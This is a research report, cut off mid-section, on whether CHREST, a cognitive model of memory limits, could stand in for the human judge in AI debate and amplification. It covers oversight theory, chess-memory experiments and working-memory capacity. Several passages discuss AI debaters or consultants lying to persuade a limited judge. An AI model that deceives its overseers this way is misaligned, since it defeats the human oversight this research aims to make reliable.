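# Can a model of human memory limits stand in for the human overseer in AI debate and amplification?

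## What are debate and amplification, and why simulate the human in them?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed two early examples, debate and amplification, in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, the person combines the answers, and the system then trains on the result. Both methods leave the person with a small job, and how small it has to be depends partly on how much one person can hold in mind. Psychologists have built computer models of that limit. One model, CHREST, grew largely out of research on chess players. It holds about three familiar patterns ("chunks") at once and needs about eight seconds to learn a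 new one. If it matches people's limits accurately, it might take the person's place, at least in experiments.

Developers need such methods because of how they train AI. People compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight tries to reduce such a problem to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human at the end of the chain as "fast becoming the weak link", and attributes this partly to the limits of human cognition under time pressure. Memory is one of those limits. A person who approves an AI agent's actions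 has to keep track of its plan, its current state and what it has already done, and according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), current interfaces are not designed to support that load.

### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with a person asking where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the two AI debaters, says Alaska. Bob, the other, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects would change the person's mind. The person ends up judging a narrow point about passports instead of comparing all the world's destinations.

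In the formal version, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent trains only to win. Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, agents trained against each other should learn that honesty is the winning strategy.

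A debate can be short because it follows a single line of disagreement through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues show this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below a million. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The judge can check that these two counts add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. Bob, her opponent, points to a false count, and Alice splits that half again. After about twenty rounds they disagree over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test.

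A theorem supports the example. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Without an opponent to criticise the answers, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and wrote that whether real people can act as the judge was an empirical question.

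In its one formal experiment, "AI safety via debate" used a neural network as the judge instead of a person. The network had been trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and got 59.4% right. Two AI players, one honest and one lying, then each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels to the network, which sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. This is encouraging but weak evidence about people, because the network was short of information, not memory, and the players could not lie about the pixels they revealed.

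Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In the holiday case, this would be one travel agent told to sell Bali whether or not it is the better choice, and a customer who can ask about passports if they think to. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues took this set-up from earlier studies, including *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for their paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Their consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a worst case in which human feedback cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. They concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat.

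### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. Nobody can grasp both designs in full, and waiting to see how each performs would take a decade. A person can still ask smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can be split further into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Copies of the model answer these smaller questions, and the person decides how to weigh the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts.

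*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to a model M. Training repeatedly updates M to imitate Amp(M). At first the model's answers are noise, so the person can answer only what they could have answered alone, and the model learns to copy those easy answers. The person can then split a slightly harder question into pieces the model can handle, the model learns to answer that question directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the person.

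The method's key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a human can coordinate several copies of the model "to perform better than a single copy". They require only a small improvement. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the combination, however inefficient it is.

### The small check at the end

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification, and they consider the two closely related. Debate works only if lying is harder than arguing against a lie in front of a human judge. Amplification works only if lying is harder than questioning a lie, with a person doing both the questioning and the judging. Both assume that a person can reliably make the small check that remains once the machines have done the rest. Later theory keeps this assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*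 (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) greatly reduces the computation an honest debater needs, but its protocols still rely on a judge who makes that last check correctly.

If people get that piece wrong in predictable ways, training goes wrong too. A 2025 agenda from UK AISI lists four claims that a developer would have to defend before trusting a system trained by debate. One is that the game rewards correct answers, and the agenda includes systematic human error among the unsolved problems that threaten this claim.

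Irving and colleagues anticipated a related problem with memory. They imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the human judge can follow only three statements at a time. In theory such a judge is still powerful, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. In practice, they thought, people restricted in this way might be weaker or make more mistakes. (The match with CHREST's three is a coincidence, since they picked their number for a thought experiment and a statement may take several chunks to hold.) They also held that a debate does no harm if it fails by ending in an honest admission of ignorance, but that a successful lie "could be disastrous".

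### Why researchers replace the person

Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so both 2018 papers included a substitute for the human from the start. For debate, Irving and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. That argument is reasonable, but its assumption that judging is easier still needs testing.

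For amplification, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on a record of the human's decisions to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how they would combine the answers. In the experiments, a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human. One of the five tasks was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. The algorithm split this task by finding where the item ends up after half the repetitions, then applying the same number again from there. Training took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more calls. They also said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world problems.

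Cost matters in research as well as in training. Kenton and colleagues used language models in place of human judges "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". Their study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. By this report's rough calculation, a person who spent five minutes on one in every hundred of those calls would need about two years of full-time work. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) is similarly meant to let researchers prototype new protocols rapidly, which is hard if every variation needs a fresh group of volunteers.

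Simulating the judge also allows experiments that are impossible with people. Someone who has judged a debate cannot judge it again as if for the first time, and no experimenter can increase their memory by one item and leave the rest of their mind unchanged. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a simulated computer user. With an empty memory, the program clicked around an unfamiliar row of icons and opened the file manager after six inputs. Given knowledge of the icons and a procedure for using them, it succeeded on the first click. Each condition was a single recorded run, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement. The equivalent for debate would be to show the same transcript to simulated judges that differ only in how much they can hold in memory.

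In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed replacing the AI debaters, rather than the human judge, with people playing their part, because language models of the time could not sustain a debate. They mainly asked whether people are good enough judges, and they listed limited cognitive capacity among the reasons for doubt. They suspected that debate would correct a judge's errors if the judge's ability was above some threshold and make them worse otherwise, but they did not know whether people are above it.

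In their informal trials, one debate failed in a way that no memory model would have predicted. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge sided with the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Machines can now argue at length, which largely removes the original reason for using human debaters, but a simulated judge cannot reveal a human weakness that nobody has built into it.

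### What a cognitive architecture would add

Most simulated judges today are large language models, usually weaker than the debaters they judge. A recent paper by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gives one reason to doubt that these models fail where people fail. A cognitive architecture, another kind of stand-in, is a program with fixed mechanisms and parameters that is meant to reproduce human thinking across many tasks. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, contrast it with an ordinary cognitive model, which usually covers a single behaviour such as sorting objects into categories. They put the number of active architectures at about 50. Besides CHREST, two of the best known are ACT-R and Soar.

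Cognitive architectures are attractive here because earlier experiments, on other tasks, have already set their parameters. Suppose a researcher is free to set a simulated judge's memory anywhere from two to ten items, finds that debate works from five upwards, and reports the result for five. That result depends on the researcher's choice of setting. A researcher who instead takes a limit of three from the chess literature can't adjust it to favor debate, so the simulation can show debate failing. It is also standard practice, according to *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017), to run the same experiment on people and on the model and compare the data. The same paper says that an architecture restricts researchers to psychologically plausible models "in the best case", so using one does not guarantee that a model is plausible.

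Even with fixed parameters, somebody has to supply the judge's knowledge and decide what it attends to. Bennett and Gobet raise this problem with an earlier CHREST model that learned to classify chess openings. It relied on hand-written rules, such as one that directed its attention to pieces under attack, and they ask whether the explanation came from the model or from the people who wrote the rules. Their successor program, CogAct, learns from raw text, chess positions and musical scores without such rules, but its task is to sort them into categories. Weighing one argument against another is a different task, and a CHREST judge might well need hand-written rules again to do it.

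Six searches of preprints and the wider web, up to early December 2026, found no published study that uses CHREST, ACT-R or Soar as the judge in an AI debate, so it appears that nobody has built such a judge. The implications of CHREST's limits for debate have so far been calculated but not tested experimentally.

In related work, *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) uses ACT-R to model people who cooperate with an AI in a game, but those people do not have to give a verdict. *Can we trust the judge*, an untested proposal posted online, would have human judges rate each claim within a debate, then measure statistically how well they separate true claims from manipulative ones. This would describe a judge's errors without simulating the thinking that produces them.

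COGENT comes closest. It borrows its division into modules from ACT-R, gives its simulated user a bounded working memory, and lets researchers edit each part separately. It exactly predicted 59.8% of 1,208 recorded human actions on a computer, compared with 53.7% for a language model given a simple instruction to act like a user. However, Chi and colleagues built its modules on a language model, and they note that the language model's original training also affects how COGENT interprets a situation. A judge built the same way could have a strict memory limit and still draw on knowledge that the limit doesn't restrict.

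## How does CHREST represent a limited human mind?

CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures) largely avoids the problem of a judge whose knowledge isn't restricted by its memory limit. It starts with almost no knowledge of a subject, learns familiar patterns from examples, and can use only a few of those patterns at a time. Fernand Gobet wrote the original program. According to the CHREST user guide, Peter Lane's current version, which anyone may download, largely reproduces and extends it.

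CHREST grew out of attempts to explain why expert chess players remember positions so well. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position of about 23 pieces for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. As Lane, Gobet and Smith recount in *Attention Mechanisms in the CHREST Cognitive Architecture* (2008), contenders for the world title made few mistakes or none. Average players did much worse, although they did not differ from the contenders in intelligence or general memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that experts recognise whole groups of pieces where novices see separate ones. They called these groups chunks and estimated that an expert knows about 50,000.

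Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, define a chunk as a meaningful unit built from smaller pieces of information of the same kind. They warn that rival architectures use the word differently. A chunk is a unit of factual knowledge in ACT-R and a unit of know-how in Soar, so a limit of three chunks in CHREST has no direct counterpart in either.

CHREST descends from EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), which Simon and Edward Feigenbaum developed in the early 1960s to explain how people learn verbal material, such as pairs of nonsense syllables. CHREST takes from EPAM the basic way of storing chunks, the two ways of learning them and several numerical parameters. It adds more realistic eye movements, and templates to explain experts' memory.

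### One look at the board

The cycle starts when a simulated eye fixates on a square. The program takes in the pieces on that square and on all squares up to two away, at most 25 of the board's 64 squares.

It then sorts those pieces through a discrimination network, a tree of tests that indexes long-term memory. Each test checks the next item in view. If White has castled, with the king on g1, a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, the program might start at the top of the tree, follow a branch for a king on g1, then a branch below it for a rook on f1, and continue until no further branch fits. The point where it stops holds a chunk.

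That chunk may include more pieces than the tests checked. If one of the extra pieces is on a different square on the real board, the program still puts it in its usual place when rebuilding the position. Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (2000) gives this as the main reason the program misplaces pieces.

Next, a pointer to the chunk enters the short-term store. The castled king and the four pieces grouped with it take up one place, as a single pawn would. The store works as a queue, so new pointers push out old ones. The exception is the largest chunk found so far, which Gobet and Simon call the hypothesis. It stays until the program finds a larger one.

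The hypothesis also guides the eye. The program takes a branch below that chunk in the network and fixates the square specified there, in effect checking for a larger familiar pattern. If this doesn't work, it falls back on simpler rules: looking at a conspicuous piece, following a line of attack or defence, visiting a new region, or choosing a square at random. The cycle repeats until the viewing time runs out, as measured by an internal clock that moves forward by a set amount for each operation, however fast the computer runs.

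CHREST's simulated eye movements match people's well. Lane and colleagues report that masters' fixations lasted 260 milliseconds on average and novices' 310, compared with 272 and 315 in the corresponding simulations. They also report that some masters overlooked immediate threats, even checkmate in one move, and that this was more likely the further apart the attacking and threatened pieces were. This fits CHREST's mechanism, which mostly learns chunks of neighbouring pieces, so a threat from across the board is less likely to be part of one.

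### Learning new chunks and adding detail

CHREST learns mainly through familiarisation, which adds to an existing chunk, and discrimination, which creates a new one. Suppose it has a chunk consisting of a king on g1 and a rook on f1. If it is then shown the same two pieces with a pawn on g2, the new pattern agrees with the chunk, so the program adds the pawn to it, which takes two seconds. If the rook is on e1 instead, the pattern conflicts with the chunk, so the program grows a new branch with a new chunk at its end, which takes eight seconds. Joining two known chunks into one or learning a new route to a chunk also takes eight seconds.

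Learning speeds up with experience, although these times stay the same. When the program adds material, it first looks that material up in its network and adds whatever chunk it finds. With a new network it can add only about one piece per step, but with a large one it can add a whole familiar group in the same eight seconds.

Chess masters can do another task between seeing a board and rebuilding it, and the interruption barely affects them. The time needed to learn a new route to a pattern helps to explain this. Gobet and Simon suggest that the player either keeps one pointer to the pattern in the short-term store throughout or, given about eight seconds, learns another route to it. Neither option is enough when there are many boards to remember, which fits the difficulty players have with more than four or five.

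### Templates

The chunks in Chase and Simon's theory seldom held more than four or five pieces. Three such chunks would cover about half a board, yet masters can reconstruct nearly all of it. Gobet and Simon proposed the template to explain this. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and slots for details that vary, and it usually represents the position after 10 or 15 moves of a familiar opening.

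One published example of a template, learned by a network of 300,000 chunks, has a core of 13 pieces. White has pawns on c4, e4, f3, g2 and h2, a bishop on e3 and a knight on c3. Black has pawns on c6, d6, f7 and g6, a knight on c5 and a bishop on g7. The template also has 13 slots. Seven are for squares and record which piece stands there, and six are for kinds of piece and record where one stands. Five of the slots have values, which put White's king on g1, a White rook on e1, a White bishop on f1, a Black knight on d7 and a Black pawn on b7.

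A single pointer gives access to 18 pieces. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, so storing five details in slots takes about 1.25 seconds, while learning five new chunks would take 40 seconds.

However, people cannot build templates on the spot. The program makes one only after it has learned a chunk of at least five elements with more than three related chunks below it that share some item, such as a square or a type of piece. (Gobet and Simon chose the threshold of three arbitrarily.) Extending a template takes at least several minutes, and possibly much longer. Therefore, only people who already know the subject can store information quickly, and this ability almost never helps with random positions. The theory differs on this point from its main rival, long-term working memory.

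### The numbers and where they come from

Gobet and Lane, in *The CHREST Architecture of Cognition* (2010), call CHREST's times "approximate but fixed". They contrast its strict limits with Soar's unlimited working memory.

The best-known values originally came from research on verbal learning and memory rather than chess. The eight seconds needed to learn a chunk is an EPAM value that Simon had drawn from experiments on verbal learning. For the capacity of three, Gobet and Simon cite both a 1985 study of memory for Chinese words and idioms and a later version of EPAM, which simulated a man who had trained himself to memorise about 100 dictated digits. The quarter of a second for a slot is also based on research on trained memorisers like him, who take that long to attach a new item to a structure they have practised.

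The time for familiarisation has a weaker basis. In *Memory for the Meaningless*, Gobet (1998) notes that EPAM's theory specifies little about this time, except that familiarisation is faster than discrimination. He arbitrarily allowed four seconds for one form of familiarisation, in which the program marks a chunk so that it can find the chunk again. Two years later, he and Simon used two seconds for adding detail to a chunk.

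The capacity varies between studies. Gobet and Simon use three, while *An Investigation into the Effect of Ageing on Expert Memory with CHREST* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2007) uses a default of four. Psychologists still dispute which number is right.

These figures are all for visual memory. CHREST has a separate store for verbal material, so a picture and its name do not compete for space, and the program can link the two when both are present. The size of the verbal store is less settled. A sample program in the user guide rejects any string of letters that breaks into more than five chunks, because a person could not hold them all in the "articulatory loop", the part of memory that rehearses sounds. Five is the cut-off in that one program, and treating it as a measured capacity would be risky.

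| What the program does | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Holds chunks in the visual store | 3 | Gobet and Simon |
| Holds chunks in the visual store (ageing study) | 4 | Smith and colleagues |
| Holds chunks in the verbal store | 5 in one sample program | CHREST user guide |
| Learns a new chunk or joins two | 8 seconds | Gobet and Simon |
| Adds detail to a chunk | 2 seconds | Gobet and Simon |
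| Fills a template slot | 250 milliseconds | Gobet and Simon |
| Places a chunk in the short-term store | 50 milliseconds | Gobet and Simon |
| Compares two symbols | 50 milliseconds | Gobet |
| Passes one test in the network | 10 milliseconds | Gobet |
| Moves the eye | 30 milliseconds | Smith and colleagues |

The table shows that the model takes a fraction of a second to recognise something familiar and many times longer to learn something unfamiliar.

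### Twenty players and three networks

Gobet and Simon tested these values on 20 chess players: five Masters, eight Experts and seven Class A players, who were the weakest group but still strong amateurs. Each player saw positions on a computer screen for between 1 and 60 seconds, then rebuilt them with a mouse. Some positions came from obscure games between masters and had 25 pieces on average. In others, the experimenters had placed the pieces on random squares.

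After one second, Masters remembered a game position about as well as Experts did after ten, and only slightly worse than Class A players did after thirty. They came close to their ceiling after about three seconds, while the other groups went on improving. To summarise these results, Gobet and Simon fitted a curve to each group:

P = 100 − B·e^(−c(t−1))

Here P is the percentage of pieces a player places correctly after t seconds. At one second the exponential term equals 1, so the score is 100 − B. The constant c measures how quickly the player memorises the remaining pieces. For game positions, c was 0.033 for Class A players, 0.074 for Experts and 0.435 for Masters.

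For the simulation, CHREST scanned several thousand positions from masters' games until it had networks of 500, 10,000 and 300,000 chunks, one for each level of skill. These sizes were chosen to roughly match what each group had recalled after five seconds. The overall level of recall therefore partly reflects this calibration, and the real test is how recall changes with time. The table gives the fitted scores after one second, as percentages of pieces recalled.

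| Group and matching network | Game positions: people | Game positions: CHREST | Random positions: people | Random positions: CHREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, 500 chunks | 24.8 | 30.2 | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| Experts, 10,000 chunks | 33.6 | 44.0 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| Masters, 300,000 chunks | 70.8 | 54.9 | 19.5 | 18.1 |

Gobet and Simon conclude that CHREST captures the human data well, which is true for random positions. For game positions, it ranks the groups correctly but understates the Masters' lead over Experts. After one second, human Masters lead by 37 points and simulated Masters by only 11. Some of this difference may be noise, because there were five Masters and the curve fits their data loosely. Gobet and Simon also suggest that real Masters may know more chunks than they gave the program.

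One extra run shows the capacity limit. With the template slots switched off, the largest network recalled 64.9% of pieces after two seconds and 64.5% after ten. The extra time didn't help, probably because the short-term store was full. Recall then rose to 80.7% at 20 seconds, enough time for two eight-second learning steps, and to 99.1% at 60. With the slots switched on, the program recalled about 84% at ten seconds. The five Masters scored between about 85% and just over 96%.

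The experiment also gives a rough count of the chunks people hold. Gobet and Simon treated pieces as one chunk if a player placed them less than two seconds apart. By this measure, Masters used 2.9 chunks after viewing the board for one second, 4.2 after four seconds and 3.3 after ten. Most of the counts fit a limit of three or four, but Class A players reached 5.4 after a minute.

CHREST did worse at predicting wrong placements. Class A players put an average of 4.5 pieces on the wrong squares in game positions, while the matching network put only 1.7. Gobet and Simon think people want to find a place for the leftover pieces even when they don't remember where they go. The program has no mechanism for guessing like this. This is a problem for simulating a judge, because a judge has to reach a verdict whether or not they have followed the argument.

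Stronger evidence for the chunking mechanism comes from CHREST's prediction that chess masters remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do. Psychologists had believed that masters had no such advantage, because Chase and Simon had found none in their three players. Gobet recalls that he and Simon were worried when the program kept producing this advantage, until they realized that a larger network is more likely to contain a chunk that happens to appear on a random board. They then reviewed 13 studies and found an advantage for masters in 12 of them.

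Critics objected that these boards were not truly random, since each still had one white king and no more than eight black pawns. CHREST predicted that the advantage would shrink on fully random boards but not vanish. Gobet and colleagues report that a 2003 experiment confirmed this, with scores close to the predicted ones. Two predictions that went against what other researchers expected are harder to explain away than a good fit after the fact, which can come from choosing convenient settings.

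### Changing the size of the store

This does not establish that the capacity is exactly three chunks. Gobet ran CHREST on random positions with stores of two, three, four and five chunks. Larger stores helped less than one might expect because chunks overlap, so each additional chunk adds fewer new pieces. He concluded that the results were consistent with a capacity of three or four. Gobet and Simon later settled on three because it fitted at least as well as larger values.

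Capacity still matters a lot. Earlier experiments found that older players remember positions less well than younger players of the same skill, and that the gap widens with longer viewing. Smith and colleagues tried to reproduce this by changing six groups of CHREST's settings in every combination. They cut the store from four chunks to one and made various operations four times slower. Only the smaller store produced a gap that widened as it did in the experiments.

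Slower learning made no detectable difference, but the longest viewing time was five seconds, too short to learn even one new chunk at the normal speed. Brief chess experiments like this one therefore cannot test the eight-second figure. The chess evidence for it comes from longer viewings, such as those in Gobet and Simon's study.

A follow-up by Smith, Lane and Gobet, *Modelling the Relationship between Visual Short-Term Memory Capacity and Recall Ability* (2008), varied capacity in finer steps, testing CHREST at every value from 1 to 10. They combined these capacities with six network sizes, from 100 to 300,000 chunks, and viewing times of one, two and four seconds. They simulated ten players for each combination, for a total of 1,800 runs of 50 positions each.

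Recall improved with capacity, but most of the improvement came from the first few chunks. At one second, a store of three chunks achieved 0.914 of the best accuracy at any capacity, and a store of four achieved 0.985. Smith and colleagues suggest that human capacity may have stayed at about four because a larger one would help little. They also caution that chess may be popular because a chessboard suits human memory.

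Caution is also needed because the simulated eye takes roughly 0.3 seconds per fixation. It can make only three or four fixations in one second, so a larger memory store would probably stay partly empty. At the longer viewing times, four chunks were enough for most of the benefit, but even four seconds is very little compared with the minutes a judge might spend on a transcript. Recall tests also give partial credit. A player who forgets one piece in 25 still scores 96%, whereas a person checking an argument may need every premise at once.

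More capacity and more time hardly helped the smallest network, which knew only 100 chunks and so recognised too little to gain much from a larger store.

CHREST also recalled less than the club players in the original experiment. Smith and colleagues attribute this to using different positions, which is plausible but untested. The pattern of the model's results was closer to people's. Like theirs, its recall improved more per second between one and two seconds than between two and four, but only when its capacity was three or four.

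### Words instead of chess pieces

A debate judge mostly reads, but CHREST has been tested less on text than on chess. One variant has simulated how children learn vocabulary, and another has reproduced their grammatical errors in several languages. *Forming Concepts of Mozart and Homer Using Short-Term and Long-Term Memory* (2020) extends CHREST to literature and music by adding a moving window of attention.

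The CHREST user guide includes a test on learning pairs of nonsense syllables, the kind of material Simon and Feigenbaum designed EPAM for. People learn the pairs faster if they already know the syllables, and knowing the second syllable in each pair helps more than knowing the first. CHREST shows the same order of difficulty but exaggerates the differences. When both syllables are unfamiliar, people need 1.8 times as many rounds of practice as when both are familiar, while CHREST needs 4.0 times as many.

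Another CHREST sample program does something close to judging. It studies 18 letter strings that follow a hidden set of rules, then decides whether new strings follow them too. People accepted 33 of 44 valid strings and rejected 36 of 44 invalid ones. CHREST averaged 33.0 and 38.2, so it matched people about as well as an ACT-R model of the same task, which scored 34 and 39. CHREST uses a crude rule. It rejects a string that breaks into more than five chunks or contains more than two single-letter chunks, and accepts everything else. A judge that worked this way would approve arguments made of familiar parts, whether or not those parts followed from one another.

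Recognition has the same weakness in chess. A variant of CHREST called CHUMP chooses moves by matching patterns on the board to moves from masters' games. Lane and colleagues explain that it plays badly because it cannot look ahead. Later programs have added some search, but the rules of chess supply the possible next moves. A simulated debate judge would probably need hand-written steps instead.

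## Does a limit of three chunks hold for people reading arguments?

CHREST's limit of three chunks comes largely from experiments in which people saw or heard something briefly and then reproduced it. A debate judge reads sentences, can usually look back at them, and has to decide whether one follows from another. Psychologists have studied some tasks closer to the judge's, and most of their results suggest a limit slightly above three.

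### From seven chunks to four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed research on immediate memory and put its limit at seven chunks, plus or minus two. According to Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Miller meant this as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and the real limit averages about four. Cowan reached the lower number by using only experiments in which he could be reasonably sure what counted as one chunk.

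Someone who notices the abbreviations FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters FBICBSIBMIRS can repeat all twelve letters while holding only four chunks. An experimenter who overlooked the abbreviations would conclude that the person can hold twelve items in memory.

Silent repetition inflates the count too. A person might recall eight items by rehearsing five of them and keeping only the other three in mind. Researchers can block rehearsal by making people say "the, the, the" while they listen to a list, and can discourage grouping by using the same few words on every trial. Cowan found nine studies that did both with short spoken items, and 16 of their 17 estimates were between three and five.

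Other experiments overload people so that they have no time to rehearse. In 1960 George Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could report about four letters. They had briefly seen more, because they could report most of a row when a tone immediately afterwards indicated which one. When the tone came a second late, they reported only 1.3 letters from the row, equivalent to about four across all three rows.

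Cowan's team had adults play a rhyming game while ignoring digits in their headphones. The game stopped occasionally, and the players had to enter the digits they had just heard. They put about 3.5 in the right position, however long the list was. When they paid attention to the digits from the start, they placed 5.4 correctly. The table shows these results alongside others from Cowan's review.

| What people had to remember | Could they rehearse or group? | Average recalled |
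|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, with full attention | Yes | 5.4 |
| Spoken digits, ignored until the list ended | Hardly | 3.5 |
| Letters flashed for a twentieth of a second | Hardly | About 4 |
| Short spoken words, while repeating another word | Hardly | Mostly 3 to 4 |
| Chinese characters with familiar names | Yes | 6.4 |
| Parts of Chinese characters, without familiar names | Hardly | 2.7 |
| The last word of each sentence in a series they read | With difficulty | 3.2 |

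The two Chinese results come from the 1985 study that Gobet and Simon cite for CHREST's capacity. Cowan considers 2.7 oddly low and speculates that people confused character parts that looked alike. If he is right, CHREST's capacity of three may be a little too small.

In chess, Chase and Simon's players had sometimes placed seven or more chunks, which seemed to contradict any limit of three or four. Gobet and Simon attribute the higher counts to the use of a physical board. A player can grasp only about half a dozen pieces at once, and pausing to pick up more made one large chunk look like two. When players used a mouse instead, the usual count fell to three or four. Lane, Gobet and Cheng (2001), in *What forms the chunks in a subject's performance?*, present CHREST's chess results as support for Cowan. This support is not fully independent, since Cowan's review also draws on the 1985 Chinese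 study and on chess research.

People differ widely around these averages. On the ignored digits, individual adults ranged from about two to almost six. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a later review by Cowan, still gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

### Fixed places or a shared resource?

Some psychologists doubt that memory has a fixed number of places. In their view, people divide a limited resource among everything they are trying to hold, so each addition weakens or blurs the rest. If a judge heard ten premises, a memory with four places would hold four of them well and lose the other six, whereas a memory that divides a resource might hold something of all ten but get the details wrong.

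Steven Luck and Edward Vogel's experiments with coloured squares seem to support the idea that memory has a fixed number of places. People saw between one and twelve squares for a tenth of a second, then another display in which one square might have changed colour. They were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. They also remembered bars that differed in size, orientation, colour and the presence of a gap as easily as bars that differed in only one of these. If detail used up a shared resource, the more complicated bars should have been harder to remember. But people can notice a large change of colour even if they remember the original colour only roughly, so near-perfect scores don't prove that they remember three squares as precisely as one.

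Recall of the ignored digits also suggests that memory has a fixed number of places, since people recalled as many digits from long lists as from short ones. But that result depends on the scoring, which gave credit only for digits in their correct positions. When Cowan's team gave credit for any digit from the list, adults scored over 90% on lists of four to six digits. Guessing raises scores under the looser rule, but Cowan still suggests that the limit may be on memory for which digit went where.

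Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found much the same with word lists. People made more errors on longer lists, mostly giving another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. He analysed the answers with two models, one in which a memory is either present or absent and one in which its strength varies continuously. In both, longer lists damaged memory for the links between words and their places but had little effect on memory for the words themselves.

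Whichever theory is right, a person with this limit could recognise every statement in a debate and still mix up who made it or which conclusion it supported. A judge simulated with CHREST would instead lose a whole chunk when a new one replaced it.

A third theory is that people can keep active in memory only as much as they can mentally run through in a short, constant period. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019) test this in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*. If it is right, people would hold fewer items when the material takes longer to run through, so a judge's capacity would vary with the wording of the debate.

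### From chessboards to prose

Cowan excludes two kinds of task from his estimates, and a judge with a transcript is in both situations. The first is tasks in which the material stays in view, because people can refill their memory after using what it holds. The second is tasks in which people must hold intermediate results while taking in new items, such as comparing each item in a series with the one three places earlier. People find this hard even though three is below the usual limit. A judge can deal with more premises in total by looking back at the transcript, but keeping track of interim conclusions leaves less room for any one comparison.

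The experiment with sentences comes closer to a judge's work than the others in the table. Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter had people read a series of sentences and remember the last word of each, and the average was 3.15 words. This is close to CHREST's limit of three, but it doesn't confirm that the limit holds for arguments, because the last words of unrelated sentences are an arbitrary list, while one premise of an argument can remind the reader of the next. Cowan's method of counting chunks works only when such links don't help people to remember, so it can't measure how many chunks a coherent paragraph takes up.

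Chunks are also hard to count because their size depends on what the reader already knows. Herbert Simon tested himself on well-known phrases such as "All's fair in love and war" and could reliably recall three, sometimes four. Each phrase was presumably one chunk for him, but a premise of the same length about an unfamiliar drug or legal rule might be several.

Readers can also organise material in layers. One man who trained himself to repeat strings of 80 or more digits split them into groups of three or four, then usually combined three groups into a larger one. After some early trouble with combining five groups, he never combined more than four. A reader might similarly hold three or four main claims, then turn to the three or four premises under one of them. This takes time, because the reader first has to store the structure in long-term memory. Layering also doesn't help the reader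 find a flaw that appears only when premises from different parts of the argument are considered together.

### How many variables can people relate?

Judging an argument means relating statements to one another, which can be harder than remembering them. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that the number of things a person must relate at once describes mental limits better than the number of items does. For example, "These two claims conflict" relates two things, and adding "unless the third is true" makes it three.

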